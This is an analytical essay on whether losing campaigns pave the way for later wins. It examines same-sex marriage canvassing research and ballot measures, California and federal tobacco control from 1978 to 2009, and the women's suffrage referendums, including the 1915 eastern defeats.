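The volunteers in California recorded that their conversations moved a quarter of undecided and opposed voters toward same-sex marriage, and that about half of those voters ended up supporting it. Since the volunteers collected the answers themselves, some voters may have answered out of politeness. A proper test needs a comparison group and a survey that voters do not connect with the volunteers.

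In December 2014 the journal *Science* published what looked like such a test. Michael LaCour, a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the political scientist Donald Green reported in *When Contact Changes Minds* that a conversation of about twenty minutes with a gay canvasser had raised support for same-sex marriage for at least nine months. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla wanted to run a similar study but could not get nearly as many people to answer their surveys. They contacted the company that had supposedly run LaCour's surveys, and it knew nothing about the project. With Peter Aronow, they showed in May 2015 that his data closely matched an older national survey. Green asked *Science* to retract the article, which it did that month. The canvassing had taken place, but LaCour had apparently invented the survey results.

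Broockman and Kalla then finished their own experiment in Miami, with the Los Angeles center and a local group. It concerned prejudice against transgender people, whom the county had recently protected from discrimination. They recruited voters for what seemed to be an unrelated series of online surveys, then randomly assigned them to a conversation about transgender people or one about recycling. The recycling visits showed who in the comparison group would have opened the door, so the two groups were alike. Across both groups, 501 voters came to the door.

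Their article, *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), reported that a single conversation of about ten minutes warmed voters' feelings toward transgender people by around 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Americans' feelings toward gay people had changed less than that, on average, between 1998 and 2012. The effect was still there three months later. Support for the antidiscrimination law also rose, and stayed higher after the researchers showed people opposing arguments. It made no difference whether the canvasser was transgender.

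Kalla and Broockman's *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020) reports larger trials, in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven places about unauthorized immigrants or transgender people. In one trial, conversations that used only arguments had no effect, while otherwise identical ones in which both people also told stories changed attitudes for at least four months. This supports the Los Angeles activists' idea about why the method works. But the effects were only 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 52nd or 53rd, so the Miami result now looks unusually large.

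Freedom to Marry says the method's effectiveness "has been proven again and again." For reducing prejudice, that is about right, though the effect is usually small. None of these trials measured votes on same-sex marriage. The closest evidence from Maine is a test of phone calls that the campaign ran with the Analyst Institute, which studies organizing methods, before expanding the program. The calls moved people by "as much as 12.2%" on an index of support, which is the best result, not the average.

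A rough calculation suggests that the conversations did not decide the Maine vote by themselves. The measure passed by about 38,000 votes, so to decide the result, the conversations would have had to win over about 19,000 people, or 15 percent of the 125,000 the campaign spoke with. The California volunteers claimed to have won over only about one in eight of the undecided and opposed voters they met, and many of the 125,000 people in Maine already agreed with the canvasser.

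### Rising support across the country

Support for same-sex marriage was also growing in places where nobody knocked on doors. By Wolfson's figures, 27 percent of Americans were in favor in 1996, about 53 percent in 2010 and 63 percent in 2015. (Gallup found 60 percent in May 2015.) Support therefore rose a little under two points a year before the message changed and two points a year afterward. If the new message had been the main cause, we would expect a faster rise after 2010. Wolfson would answer that keeping up the old pace was an achievement because the people still to be won over were harder to convince, which may be true but can't be established from these figures.

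In Maine, the side favoring same-sex marriage gained between five and six points from 2009 to 2012, about the same as the national trend. In polls that Wolfson and a colleague cite in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, national support rose from 38 percent in 2004 to 59 percent a decade later, or about six points every three years. The two Maine elections also drew different voters. About 569,000 people voted on the question in 2009, and far more did in 2012, when a presidential race brought out younger people.

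Maine was the foundations' best evidence of success, according to an evaluation they commissioned. Support there rose from 47 percent in November 2009 to 53 percent in June 2011, after a year and a half of public education, and then stayed there until the vote. But the big conversation program began only in March 2011, so if those polls are right, most of the conversations took place while support was flat. They may have helped hold it steady against the other side's advertising, but the evidence for that is also mixed. A campaign leader told Salon (2012) that the campaign's own polls had support at 55 to 58 percent that summer, compared with 47 to 51 percent at the same point in 2009. In both years the final vote was at or below the bottom of the range. Campaigners in 2012 seem to have won because they started with more support, not because they had learned to prevent late losses.

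A comparison of the states supports the same conclusion. Maryland's campaign did not meet Freedom to Marry's conditions for funding, so the group gave it advice but no money or staff. It still won, with money from another national organization, the Human Rights Campaign. President Obama's endorsement that May probably helped in Maryland, since polls showed support among Black voters rising by as much as ten points almost immediately. In Washington, campaigners estimated that their early public education had added one to three points, and they won by more than seven. North Carolina approved a ban in May 2012 with 61 percent of the vote. All four states that voted for same-sex marriage in November also voted for Obama that day, and they were among the places where one would have expected the first wins.

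The campaigns may still have helped. Court cases, weddings and eight years of public argument presumably contributed to the national trend, and some of that argument took place in campaigns that lost. A well-run campaign can also matter a great deal when the vote is close. If the new methods added two or three points in a state, then at the rate support was rising, they brought a win there forward by about a year. That matters a lot to the couples concerned, though it is a weaker claim than saying the earlier defeats made victory possible.

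### What the bans cost

By the end of 2008, 30 states had constitutional provisions against same-sex marriage, according to Gramlich and Vestal's *A Roundup of State Ballot Measures*. North Carolina later became the 31st. The count includes Hawaii, whose amendment only allowed the legislature to impose a ban.

The harm is clearest in California and Maine, where same-sex couples lost a right they had or were about to get. Californians could not marry a same-sex partner from November 2008 until June 2013, and Maine's repeal delayed the first weddings by more than three years. Elsewhere, it is harder to judge how much harm the amendments added. Same-sex couples in Ohio already could not marry when the state's amendment passed in 2004, but it removed the chance that a state court or legislature would let them marry before the Supreme Court's *Obergefell* ruling in June 2015. The broader amendments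 also took away benefits that couples already had. Michigan's highest court ruled that the state's amendment prohibited domestic partnership benefits such as health insurance.

The defeats also hindered later campaigns. When the strategists revised their plan in 2010, they noted that the amendments had left fewer states where they could still hope to win marriage or civil unions. They had planned to add states until the Supreme Court was ready, and each new ban made that harder. Until November 2012, opponents could also say that they had never lost a vote.

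The decision to fight did not cause all of this. Opponents of same-sex marriage put the bans on the ballot, and the bans would probably have passed by wider margins if nobody had campaigned against them. But anyone who counts the volunteers and the research as gains from these defeats should also count the bans as losses. Voters repealed the bans in Nevada in 2020, in California, Colorado and Hawaii in 2024, and in Virginia in 2026. The other 26 are still in state constitutions, though states cannot enforce them against same-sex couples as long as *Obergefell* stands.

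## Tobacco control in California and Congress, 1978 to 2009

After losing in Maine, supporters of same-sex marriage went back to the same voters and won. Californians who wanted limits on indoor smoking also tried a second statewide vote in 1980, but lost again by nearly the same margin. They then took their proposal to city councils, and by the end of 1986 more than a hundred California cities and counties had passed similar limits. When a national tobacco bill failed in Congress in 1998, health groups could not switch venues so easily, and they waited eleven years for a law.

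### Propositions 5 and 10

In the early 1970s most Americans thought it rude to ask someone not to smoke. The few who objected to breathing other people's smoke formed small local groups, many of them called Group Against Smoking Pollution, or GASP. Two lawyers, Peter Hanauer and Paul Loveday, led the one in Berkeley. In April 1977 they persuaded the city council to restrict smoking in indoor public places and require nonsmoking sections in restaurants. The state legislature would not pass a similar law, so they wrote one themselves and got it onto the November 1978 ballot as Proposition 5.

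*Tobacco War* (Glantz and Balbach, 2000) bases this history partly on the tobacco companies' confidential papers, which lawsuits later made public. Stanton Glantz, a medical researcher at the University of California, joined the campaign for Proposition 5 and took part in many of the later fights, so the book is also one side's account.

Volunteers qualified the measure for only $50,000, and early polls showed voters three to one in favor. The tobacco companies had started planning before they saw the text. They set up a committee called Californians for Common Sense, controlled it from behind the scenes and kept it from discussing health. Their pollster asked people how they would vote if the measure cost taxpayers different amounts. At $500,000, 71 percent were in favor, but support fell to 54 percent at $5 million and 41 percent at $20 million. Consultants working for the companies then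 estimated the cost at $43 million, including $19.7 million for no-smoking signs. They had priced the signs at $27.50 each and had also made a square root error, which inflated the cost of the signs a thousandfold. Somebody leaked the poll and the estimates, and Glantz and Loveday called press conferences to explain the mistake. Few reporters understood what a square root was, and the companies soon ran a radio advertisement that made fun of the lower figure.

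California's Proposition 5 lost by 54.4 percent to 45.6, according to *Regulation of Smoking* (1978), an archive's record of the vote. Tobacco companies spent $6.4 million on the campaign, and the measure's supporters spent $633,465. But in surveys after the election, 71 percent of voters said they would support some regulation of smoking in public places. *Campaign Report-Proposition 5* (Pepples, 1978), a confidential review by a vice president of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, concluded that the fight in California was not over.

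When friends urged Loveday to try again, he said he was going to make some money, but two weeks later he was planning Proposition 10. A consulting firm had offered to manage the campaign and raise the money for it by mail. He and Hanauer rewrote the text to remove provisions the industry had mocked, such as a requirement for partitions and an exemption for rock concerts, and to limit what the government could spend on signs. The consultants quit after two months because too few people sent money. Volunteers finished the signature drive, partly by approaching people waiting in line to see *The Empire Strikes Back*.

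The industry's consultants knew that 72 percent of voters favored restrictions. Their campaign plan, quoted in SourceWatch's *How many times do we have to say "No?"*, was to turn this into "an anti-government regulation sentiment." The companies spent only $2.7 million in 1980, most of it in the last few weeks, because their spending had become an issue in 1978. Supporters spent $707,678 and lost by 53.4 percent to 46.6, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 10, Smoking and Non-Smoking Sections Initiative (1980)*. Although the measure was better drafted and the companies spent less than half as much as in 1978, supporters gained only one percentage point.

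### From the state to the cities

A month later, five veterans of these campaigns met in Hanauer's living room. They had concluded that they could never raise enough money to answer the industry's advertising statewide. Their one clear success was Berkeley, so they decided to repeat it one city at a time. They renamed their organization Californians for Nonsmokers' Rights and raised money from the mailing list the two campaigns had built. One of the five, Chuck Mawson, quit his job selling computers to work for it full time. In July 1981, eight months after the second defeat, the small town of Ukiah passed an ordinance almost identical to Proposition 10. Twenty-one cities and counties had passed ordinances by May 1983.

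In California, we can trace people, a list and a draft from a losing campaign to a winning one. Some of what the winning campaign used was older than the defeats. Berkeley had passed its ordinance before Proposition 5, and Online Archive of California's *Guide to the Peter Hanauer Tobacco Control Papers, 1976-1994* traces the new organization back to a GASP group that Hanauer helped found in 1976. The two losing campaigns added the statewide list, the draft and some knowledge of how the industry fought. Hanauer's group never again sponsored a statewide vote on where people could smoke.

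Council members knew the local campaigners personally, and advertising mattered less to them than to voters across the state. Outsiders also risked annoying people. Before the small city of Del Mar voted on a strict smoking ban in 1987, the Los Angeles Times' *Del Mar to Vote on Nation’s Strictest Smoking Proposal* quoted a regional director of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, as saying it was hard for an outsider to tell people how to vote "without causing a backlash."

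The industry had learned this in San Francisco. In May 1983 the city's Board of Supervisors voted 10 to 1 to require employers to accommodate nonsmokers, and to ban smoking in a work area if no arrangement satisfied the nonsmokers there. The tobacco companies paid $40,000 for signatures to force a citywide vote on the ordinance, known as Proposition P, and budgeted more than $1 million for the campaign. The ordinance's defenders had about $125,000. They had twice seen the industry campaign through a committee of supposedly ordinary citizens, so this time they focused their campaign on the industry's involvement. Loveday and other volunteer lawyers demanded that broadcasters name the real sponsor of the industry's advertisements, as federal law required, and the local NBC stations agreed. The defenders' advertisements urged voters to tell the tobacco industry to butt out of San Francisco.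 The ordinance survived by 1,259 votes.

The industry's confidential *Post Election Report Proposition P San Francisco, California* (1984) called the industry's campaign a failure but concluded that nothing else could have been done. Glantz and Balbach quote the industry's consultants as saying that the other side had run a more focused campaign than in 1978 and 1980. This is good evidence that the campaigners had learned from losing, although consultants explaining a defeat to a client have some reason to praise the winners. The campaigners also had new advantages, including a much smaller electorate and the support of the mayor and almost every supervisor.

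In the industry's surveys, the share of people who thought secondhand smoke was harmful also rose, from 49 percent in 1978 to 59 percent in 1983. Glantz and Balbach think the lost campaigns helped educate voters and that the industry's advertising against Proposition 5 made people more aware of secondhand smoke. But a 1978 Roper Organization survey for the industry found that concern had risen sharply over the previous four years, so the campaigns at most added to a change already under way.

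The group changed its name to Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights in 1984 and began helping people in other states. By October 1988, 289 cities and counties nationwide had ordinances restricting smoking at work, and 158 of them were in California.

### The tobacco tax of 1988

In 1988 Californians approved Proposition 99, which added 25 cents to the tax on a pack of cigarettes and reserved a fifth of the money for preventing smoking. The idea came from Gerald Meral, an environmentalist who wanted money for conservation, and Curt Mekemson of the American Lung Association, who wanted a larger tax that would also pay for prevention. Most veterans of Propositions 5 and 10 did not want to be involved. Hanauer said he had been bitten twice and was in no mood to try again. Glantz told the organizers they had no chance and went to Vermont to write a statistics textbook, though he later said he was pleased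 to have been wrong.

The veterans had concluded from their defeats that nobody could beat the tobacco industry in a statewide vote, but by 1988 this was no longer true. The experience that helped them in San Francisco also made them too cautious to try another statewide campaign, and Hanauer later said it was fortunate that the campaign had found fresh blood. The veterans still helped. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights let the new campaign use its mailing list and volunteer network, and Ken Masterton, who had managed the defense of Proposition P, ran the signature drive. *A Phone Call Forces Me to GASP*, a personal account of Proposition 99 from Wandering through Time and Place, traces the measure's roots to the 1970s, before both defeats, when the Lung Association in Sacramento worked with GASP on one of the country's first nonsmoking ordinances.

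The organizers of Proposition 99 planned to lose in the legislature before taking their tobacco tax to the voters. Early in 1987 their ally in the state assembly, Lloyd Connelly, introduced the tax as a bill after telling potential supporters that he expected the tobacco lobby to kill it. More than thirty such bills had failed since 1967. The organizers wanted to use the bill to build their coalition, test their arguments, expose their draft to criticism and show voters that the legislature would not act. In May only seven of the tax committee's sixteen members came to the hearing, and the bill died.

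The campaigners had been unusually open about expecting to lose, and the defeat did them little harm because they had already decided what to do next. But the industry's lobbyists also used those months, recruiting business and Hispanic groups to oppose the tax. They persuaded the California Medical Association, which had reportedly pledged $1 million to the coming ballot campaign, to offer only a token sum. The lobbyists told the Tobacco Institute that the "crushing" result in committee had weakened potential support.

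To attract doctors and hospitals to the coalition, the organizers raised the share of the new tax that would pay for medical care from 27.5 percent to 45 percent and cut the share for education and prevention from 47.5 percent to 20 percent. The hospitals did what they had agreed to do, but the medical association collected 2 percent of the signatures and later lobbied for still more of the money. By the end of the 1993–94 budget period, the legislature had moved $190 million from anti-smoking education into medical services.

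The industry spent $21.4 million on the 1988 campaign, while supporters of the measure spent $1.6 million. In the industry's most effective advertisement, an undercover police officer warned that the tax would cause smuggling and a crime wave. Support fell from 72 percent in August to 58 percent in September. The campaign's director, Jack Nicholl, then discovered that the officer had a desk job and had played a murderer in a Hollywood film. His team sent clips to television stations, and the industry withdrew the advertisement. The measure passed with 58.2 percent of the vote, according to SF Weekly's *Opening Pandoras Box* (1999). Nicholl believed the companies would have continued to gain ground if they had kept talking about crime.

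It is hard to say how much the defeats of 1978 and 1980 helped Californians. According to Berkeley Media Studies Group's *Tobacco*, Arizona restricted smoking in some public places in 1973 and Minnesota passed a broader law in 1975. The idea was therefore already spreading. The political scientist Martha Derthick counts California among the states with especially strong anti-tobacco movements, where one would expect early laws even without the defeats. A group that had gone straight from Berkeley to other cities in 1977 might have won ordinances sooner, though it would have lacked the statewide mailing list and might have been less prepared for the industry in San Francisco.

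### What the industry learned

In 1986 the chairman of Brown & Williamson warned in a speech that the industry had a fairly good record against state restrictions but could still lose "in bits and pieces" at the local level. The industry responded with state laws that took away cities' power to regulate smoking, a tactic called preemption. It had used the same tactic in Congress in 1965, when health advocates won the first warning labels on cigarettes in exchange for a ban on state and local limits on cigarette advertising (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, *Compromise or Capitulation?*, 2009). By December 1990 six states had stopped their cities from passing various kinds of tobacco control laws.

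The industry had more trouble overriding local ordinances in California because campaigners there were watching for such attempts. In November 1990 Philip Morris flew Willie Brown, the speaker of the California assembly, to New York for a secret meeting. Brown advised the industry to seek a law that would override local ordinances, disguise it as comprehensive tobacco control, and pretend to oppose it. The industry's allies began moving such a bill through the legislature in 1991. Someone then leaked health groups and reporters a memo describing the plan, and the bill died.

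Preemption also divided the health groups. Assembly member Terry Friedman, an ally, introduced AB 13, a bill to make workplaces smoke-free. The state's restaurant association would support it only if it replaced local ordinances with a single statewide rule. The cancer, heart and lung associations accepted this condition. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights opposed the bill because it feared that legislators would weaken the limits on smoking and keep the preemption. AB 13 passed in 1994 with exceptions, though cities could still regulate the exempted places. It made California's bars smoke-free from January 1998. Glantz, who had also opposed the bill, walked into a bar on the first day and was surprised to find the air clear.

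Philip Morris answered AB 13 with a ballot measure, Proposition 188, which would have replaced local ordinances with weak state rules. The company presented the measure as tobacco control, which CancerNetwork's *New tobacco industry strategy appear anti tobacco UCSF study concludes* describes as a departure from the industry's habit of disputing the science on secondhand smoke. Tim Hyde, an executive at rival RJ Reynolds, advised against the plan in an internal memo. He warned that losing would establish the official position of California's voters and make it much harder for legislators and local officials to resist smoking bans. Philip Morris went ahead and lost in November 1994.

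Hyde had noticed that a lost ballot measure gives officials a public vote count to cite against the losers. People who talk about losing forward tend to leave out this drawback. Hanauer and his friends may have avoided it after 1980 because both votes had been fairly close and everyone's polls still showed support for some kind of restriction.

### The national deal that failed

The federal effort began with lawsuits. By the late 1990s, 41 states had sued the tobacco companies over the cost of treating sick smokers. In April 1997 the heads of Philip Morris and RJ Reynolds met secretly with trial lawyers and state attorneys general at a hotel in Virginia. Matthew Myers of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids was the only representative of the public health groups there. In June the negotiators announced a settlement. The companies would pay $368.5 billion, restrict their advertising and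 accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In return they wanted protection from lawsuits, which required an act of Congress.

Some of Myers's allies attacked him as a traitor. Glantz and others thought the settlement was a trick, wanted to see the industry bankrupt, and trusted cities and states more than the federal government. C. Everett Koop, a former surgeon general, and David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, wanted a federal law but held out for a tougher one and higher taxes.

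In 1998 Senator John McCain's committee approved a tobacco bill by 19 votes to 1, according to Publishers Weekly. The bill's cost to the industry then rose to $516 billion, according to The Christian Century, while the legal protection it offered the companies shrank to little more than an annual cap on payments. The companies withdrew their support and advertised heavily against the bill. In June its supporters could not find the 60 votes needed to end debate in the Senate. That November the companies settled with the states for about $206 billion over 25 years, with milder limits on marketing than the bill's and no role for the FDA.

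Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, had fought the industry since the 1960s. In his 2001 book *Smoke in Their Eyes*, he argued that his own movement had wasted the opportunity of a lifetime because its leaders disagreed about what counted as a good outcome and some found it easier to keep fighting than to compromise. A reporter who had covered the bill agreed with him in a Washington Monthly review, *What Were They Smoking* (2001), and added that the states spent most of their settlement money on things other than reducing smoking. Pertschuk also faulted Myers for failing to keep important allies informed.

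In a review also titled *Smoke in their eyes*, Shatenstein thinks the book's author, Pertschuk, is too lenient with Myers. Myers chose on his own to attend the secret meeting, and Shatenstein argues that Myers could hardly expect people he had not consulted to follow him. Shatenstein also notes that Pertschuk interviewed most of the main participants but not Glantz. Glantz and Balbach hold the industry responsible, saying that Congress strengthened the bill until the companies and their political allies killed it.

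Pertschuk's argument is most convincing for the second half of 1997, when the companies still supported a deal. By the spring of 1998, even a united movement would have faced their advertising and their allies in the Senate. The movement also had little control over whether another chance would come. An article in The New York Review of Books argued at the time that the bill resulted from the power of trial lawyers, and traced it to a lawyer in Pascagoula, Mississippi. If that is right, the lawsuits had done more to create this opportunity than years of campaigning against smoking, and campaigners who let it pass could not assume that their own work would produce another.

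### The 2009 law

While Congress argued, the FDA had been trying to regulate tobacco on its own. In 1996 it claimed authority over tobacco and issued rules against marketing to young people. The companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the agency in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*. The majority relied on six tobacco laws that Congress had passed since 1965, beginning with the one on warning labels, as evidence that Congress had reserved the subject for itself. It noted that Congress had also rejected several bills to give the FDA this power, but said it was not relying on those rejections. The earlier compromise on warning labels therefore hurt the health groups more in this case than the defeat of those bills did.

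After that ruling, only Congress could give the FDA the power it wanted. Congress did so in June 2009 with the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which passed the Senate 79 to 17, according to Slow Boring's *The forgotten politics of “big tobacco”*. Glantz and colleagues describe the law as a compromise between health groups and Philip Morris that grew out of the 1997 settlement. The law kept many of the settlement's public health provisions.

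| Proposed in 1997 | In the 2009 Act |
|---|---|
| FDA authority over tobacco products | Yes |
| Limits on advertising and marketing | Yes, including the FDA's 1996 rules on marketing to young people |
| Regulation of ingredients | Yes, but the FDA cannot ban cigarettes or reduce nicotine to zero |
| Protection from lawsuits | No |
| National payment of $368.5 billion | No; the states had settled separately in 1998 |

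The Act also required large graphic warnings and restored the power over cigarette advertising that states and cities had lost in 1965. The FDA later used its new authority to ban some popular marketing terms and, in 2020, to restrict certain flavored e-cigarettes.

Glantz and colleagues thought the health groups had settled for too little. The bill's supporters had agreed on the basic terms several years earlier, when they expected Republicans to control the government for a long time, and did not renegotiate after the Democrats won the 2008 election. The law therefore gave tobacco companies and growers nonvoting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee, exempted menthol from the ban on flavors, and stopped states from setting their own product standards. Campaigners who revive an old draft can easily revive its concessions too. But Philip Morris's support may have won many of those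 79 votes, and the critics do not show that a stronger bill would have passed.

Both sides of the 1997 argument can cite the result in their favor. Glantz's side can point out that the companies never got the legal protection they wanted most. Pertschuk's side can answer that the Senate had already removed most of that protection in 1998, and that the country waited eleven more years for the other measures.

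The Californians recovered much faster than the national groups. They could take their ordinance to hundreds of councils, and a refusal in one city did not stop them from trying the next. They also agreed on a plan within weeks of losing, while the national groups were still accusing one another of betrayal. But councils could not regulate what went into a cigarette, and only Congress could authorize the FDA to do so. Derthick attributes Congress's long reluctance partly to differences between states, some of which grew tobacco or had many more smokers than others.

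The delay probably led to more deaths, but the number depends on how well an earlier law would have worked. Glantz and Balbach put American deaths from tobacco at about half a million a year. If, for illustration, a 1998 law would eventually have prevented 1 percent of them, the eleven-year delay led to about 55,000 deaths. Cities and states kept passing their own laws in the meantime, so some of the people an earlier federal law would have helped probably quit or never started anyway. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights' *Founder, Fighter, Force for Clean Air* now counts more than 13,000 state, county and local laws that restrict smoking.

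## Women's suffrage referendums and the 1915 defeats

Peter Hanauer and his friends gave up on statewide votes on smoking after losing two. American suffragists had lost 38 statewide votes by the end of 1918 and were still trying. In most states, women could gain full voting rights only if a majority of male voters approved a change to the state constitution. Men voted on this 53 times between 1867 and 1918 and approved it 15 times, according to Ballotpedia's *State women's suffrage ballot measures*. Texas rejected it in 1919. In August 1920, the Nineteenth Amendment made such votes unnecessary by forbidding every state to deny women the vote.

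### First votes and repeat votes

Ballotpedia's complete list of these votes includes states where suffrage never won a referendum, which stories of victory after defeat usually leave out. Of the 30 states that voted, 24 rejected suffrage the first time. Nine of those 24 later approved it in a referendum. The other 15 never did, though 13 of them voted only once. The list also allows a comparison between first votes and later ones.

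| Period | First votes won | Repeat votes won |
|---|---|---|
| 1867 to 1909 | 3 of 13 | 1 of 8 |
| 1910 to 1919 | 3 of 17 | 8 of 16 |

From 1910, suffragists won half of their repeat votes but fewer than one in five of their first ones. This could be because losing helped them, or because they mostly got a second vote in states where support was already high, and we can't tell which from the table.

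The results within single states don't suggest that defeats steadily built support. In Oregon, the share of voters in favor fell from 48 percent in 1900 to 44 percent in 1906, 39 percent in 1908 and 37 percent in 1910. The measure then passed with 52 percent in 1912. By then women could vote in Washington and California, and Oregon's suffragists asked why they should not have the same right as women in neighboring states.

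A quick second attempt can go badly, as it did in Michigan. In November 1912, suffragists there lost by 760 votes out of nearly half a million, amid strong signs of fraud. The legislature gave them another vote the following April, with about a month to campaign, and they lost by 96,000. In *Women's Suffrage*, an insiders' account, national suffrage association leaders Carrie Chapman Catt and Nettie Rogers Shuler describe tired campaigners, overconfident supporters and a municipal election that interested few rural voters.

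### California, 1896 and 1911

California's suffragists lost their first referendum, in 1896, by 55 percent to 45. They had seen little open opposition and had followed advice not to provoke the liquor trade, which feared that women would vote for prohibition. San Francisco and Alameda counties together rejected the measure by about 27,400 votes, more than the statewide margin of 26,744, so the rest of the state very narrowly favored it.

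Catt and Shuler blame Chinese American voters for the defeat, but by their own estimate only about 5,000 were eligible, far too few to explain it. Selina Solomons, a San Francisco suffragist, went through the voting records at City Hall and reports in *How We Won the Vote in California* that well-off precincts voted three to one against suffrage, just like poor immigrant ones. Her evidence is better than theirs, and it also undermines the claim, common among suffragists, that immigrants were to blame for their defeats.

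The 1896 campaign did not leave a strong organization behind. Many of its discouraged members turned to general civic reform, and FoundSF, a San Francisco history site, describes the movement as languishing until 1906. Lillian Harris Coffin then led a new effort to lobby the legislature, which fell two votes short in 1907 and lost heavily in 1909. Solomons saw an advantage in the 1909 defeat because it forced opponents to show themselves. Coffin toured the state describing corruption in the legislature. At a suffrage convention in Stockton, she revealed that Governor James Gillett had promised his support and later told her he was only fooling, and the newspapers took up the story. The Republican Party did not renominate him, though reformers who favored women's suffrage were already taking over the party. The reformers won the 1910 election, and in January 1911 the new legislature put suffrage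 on the ballot by 33 votes to 5 in one house and 65 to 12 in the other.

This time the suffragists expected to lose the cities and concentrated on rural districts. Cooney's *A Brief Summary of the 1911 Campaign* describes more than 10,000 local supporters, who used billboards, automobile tours and over three million pieces of literature. *Women Win Votes at Low Cost in California*, a newspaper report of the time, put the campaign's cost at about $26,000. The 1896 campaign had cost $18,000. All the political parties supported the measure, and it passed by 3,587 votes.

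Suffragists had learned from the 1896 returns where their opponents were strongest, but they needed the reformers' victory to get back on the ballot. Opinion had probably also shifted on its own. San Francisco voted 38 percent in favor in 1911, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Votes for women!’* (2022). If Solomons's three-to-one figure is right, support there had been about 25 percent in 1896, so it rose about 13 points even in a city the campaign expected to lose.

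The day after the vote, newspapers announced that suffrage had lost. Ms.'s *Today in Feminist History* (2020) quotes a campaigner's response: "We are merely aroused to make a harder fight next time." The rural returns then reversed the result. If about 1,800 men had voted the other way, the campaign would have lost a second time, despite the lessons of 1896.

### The four eastern defeats

New Jersey voted on 19 October 1915, and New York, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts voted two weeks later. All four states rejected women's suffrage.

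| State | In favor, 1915 (%) | Obstacle to another vote | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 47 | Five-year wait | No second vote |
| New York | 43 | Needed approval by the legislature twice | Won in 1917 with 54% |
| New Jersey | 42 | Five-year wait | No second vote |
| Massachusetts | 35 | Leaders thought it futile | No second vote |

Pennsylvania came closer to passing women's suffrage than New York did, but its constitution prevented suffragists from trying again until 1920. New Jersey had the same rule, so suffragists in both states had to wait even though they were eager to continue.

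New York had no such rule, and its suffragists had an unusually strong organization. In 1909 they founded the Woman Suffrage Party in New York City, modeled on the city's political machines. It had a leader for each of the city's 63 assembly districts and tried to recruit a captain for each of the 2,127 election districts. Catt and Shuler put its city membership at 20,000 in 1910 and more than 500,000 in 1917. The 1915 campaign cost about $95,000. Three days after losing, suffragists met in Manhattan and pledged $100,000 for the next one.

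Suffragists also learned from the loss what to fix. Opponents had said throughout 1915 that women did not want to vote, and suffragists had answered that a million New York women did, but could not prove it. For the second campaign, they went door to door and collected 1,030,000 women's signatures. They also enrolled 10,000 watchers and poll workers for election day, up from 6,330 in 1915.

The suffragists' organization also helped them with the political parties, none of which had endorsed the measure in 1915. By 1917, some leaders of Tammany Hall, New York City's Democratic machine, were married to suffrage captains, and days before the vote these men persuaded Tammany to stay neutral. The city had rejected suffrage by at least 80,000 votes in 1915 but now favored it by 103,863, while the rest of the state opposed it by 1,510.

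Catt had led the 1915 campaign in New York, so she had reason to credit its methods. She and Shuler acknowledge other causes, including women's war work and the weakening of the liquor interests as national prohibition advanced. But those causes were also present in other states, and suffragists lost in Maine in 1917 with 35 percent of the vote. In Ohio, where they had already lost in 1912 and 1914, voters refused to let women vote even for president. Support there was only three points higher than in 1914, while support in New York had risen eleven points in two years. (Between Maine's two votes on same-sex marriage, support rose five to six points in three years.) New York's organization therefore probably made a difference, but suffragists had begun building it six years before the defeat. The defeat contributed the petition plan and some experience.

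New York's victory also helped women elsewhere. The state had the largest delegation in the House of Representatives, and many of its members would now need women's votes. The House approved the federal amendment two months later, although the Senate did not.

### Massachusetts and Senator Weeks

Massachusetts was the worst of the four defeats. Suffragists had held a parade with 25 bands, and the governor and Boston's mayor supported them. But the Republican organization that dominated the state was unmoved, and WGBH's *In 1915 Mass Rejected Giving Women the Vote in a Landslide* (2014) describes Catholic parishes campaigning against the measure. One suffrage leader, Gertrude Halladay Leonard, pointed out that one man in three now supported suffrage and that they had "only to convince half as many more," as quoted in the National Park Service's *The 1915 Suffrage Referendum in Massachusetts*.

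Her arithmetic was correct, but support had hardly grown in twenty years. In an advisory vote in 1895, 37 percent had favored letting women vote in local elections. The comparison is rough because the 1895 question was narrower and some women could vote on it.

Many suffragists in Massachusetts turned to the federal amendment instead. The amendment fell two votes short in the Senate in October 1918, and the national association decided to campaign against four senators who opposed it, including John Weeks of Massachusetts. Weeks lost that November to David Walsh, who had supported the 1915 measure as governor. According to Surf Wiki, observers gave the suffragists' campaign part of the credit for Weeks's defeat.

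This is weak evidence, since observers could not know how many votes the suffragists had moved, and a former governor was a strong opponent anyway. But the tactic was a sensible way to use a minority, because one voter in three is too few to pass a referendum but can easily decide a race between two candidates. Again, the state's suffrage organization was much older than the 1915 defeat.

On election night in 1915 Anna Howard Shaw, the national association's president, said, "We have lost nothing." According to Dismore, a historian who wrote for *Ms.*, Shaw argued that the campaign had won hundreds of thousands of supporters and that only the opponents had lost ground. That was a reasonable prediction for New York. In New Jersey and Pennsylvania, though, the state constitutions barred another vote for five years. Women in the other three states gained full voting rights through the Nineteenth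 Amendment, less than three years after New York's women. They benefited from victories elsewhere, as Evan Wolfson later expected same-sex couples in losing states to do.

### The organized opposition

The advisory vote of 1895 led women in Massachusetts to found the country's first organization against women's suffrage, according to the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Massachusetts Debates a Woman’s Right to Vote*. The suffragists lost that vote, and their opponents kept the organization going afterward. It had 37,000 female members by 1915, according to Mass Moments, a state history project, and it supplied speakers, pamphlets and money to oppose that year's referendum.

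Opponents of suffrage from eight states and Washington, D.C., formed a national association in November 1911, the month after suffragists won in California. O’Carroll (2014) reports in an honors thesis, *The Instinct of Every Real Woman*, that the association claimed over 100,000 members within a year and had 26 state affiliates by 1919. Its leaders were mostly in the East, and the anti-suffrage movement spread to other regions as suffragists campaigned there. The timing suggests that suffrage victories alarmed opponents at least as much as losing campaigns did.

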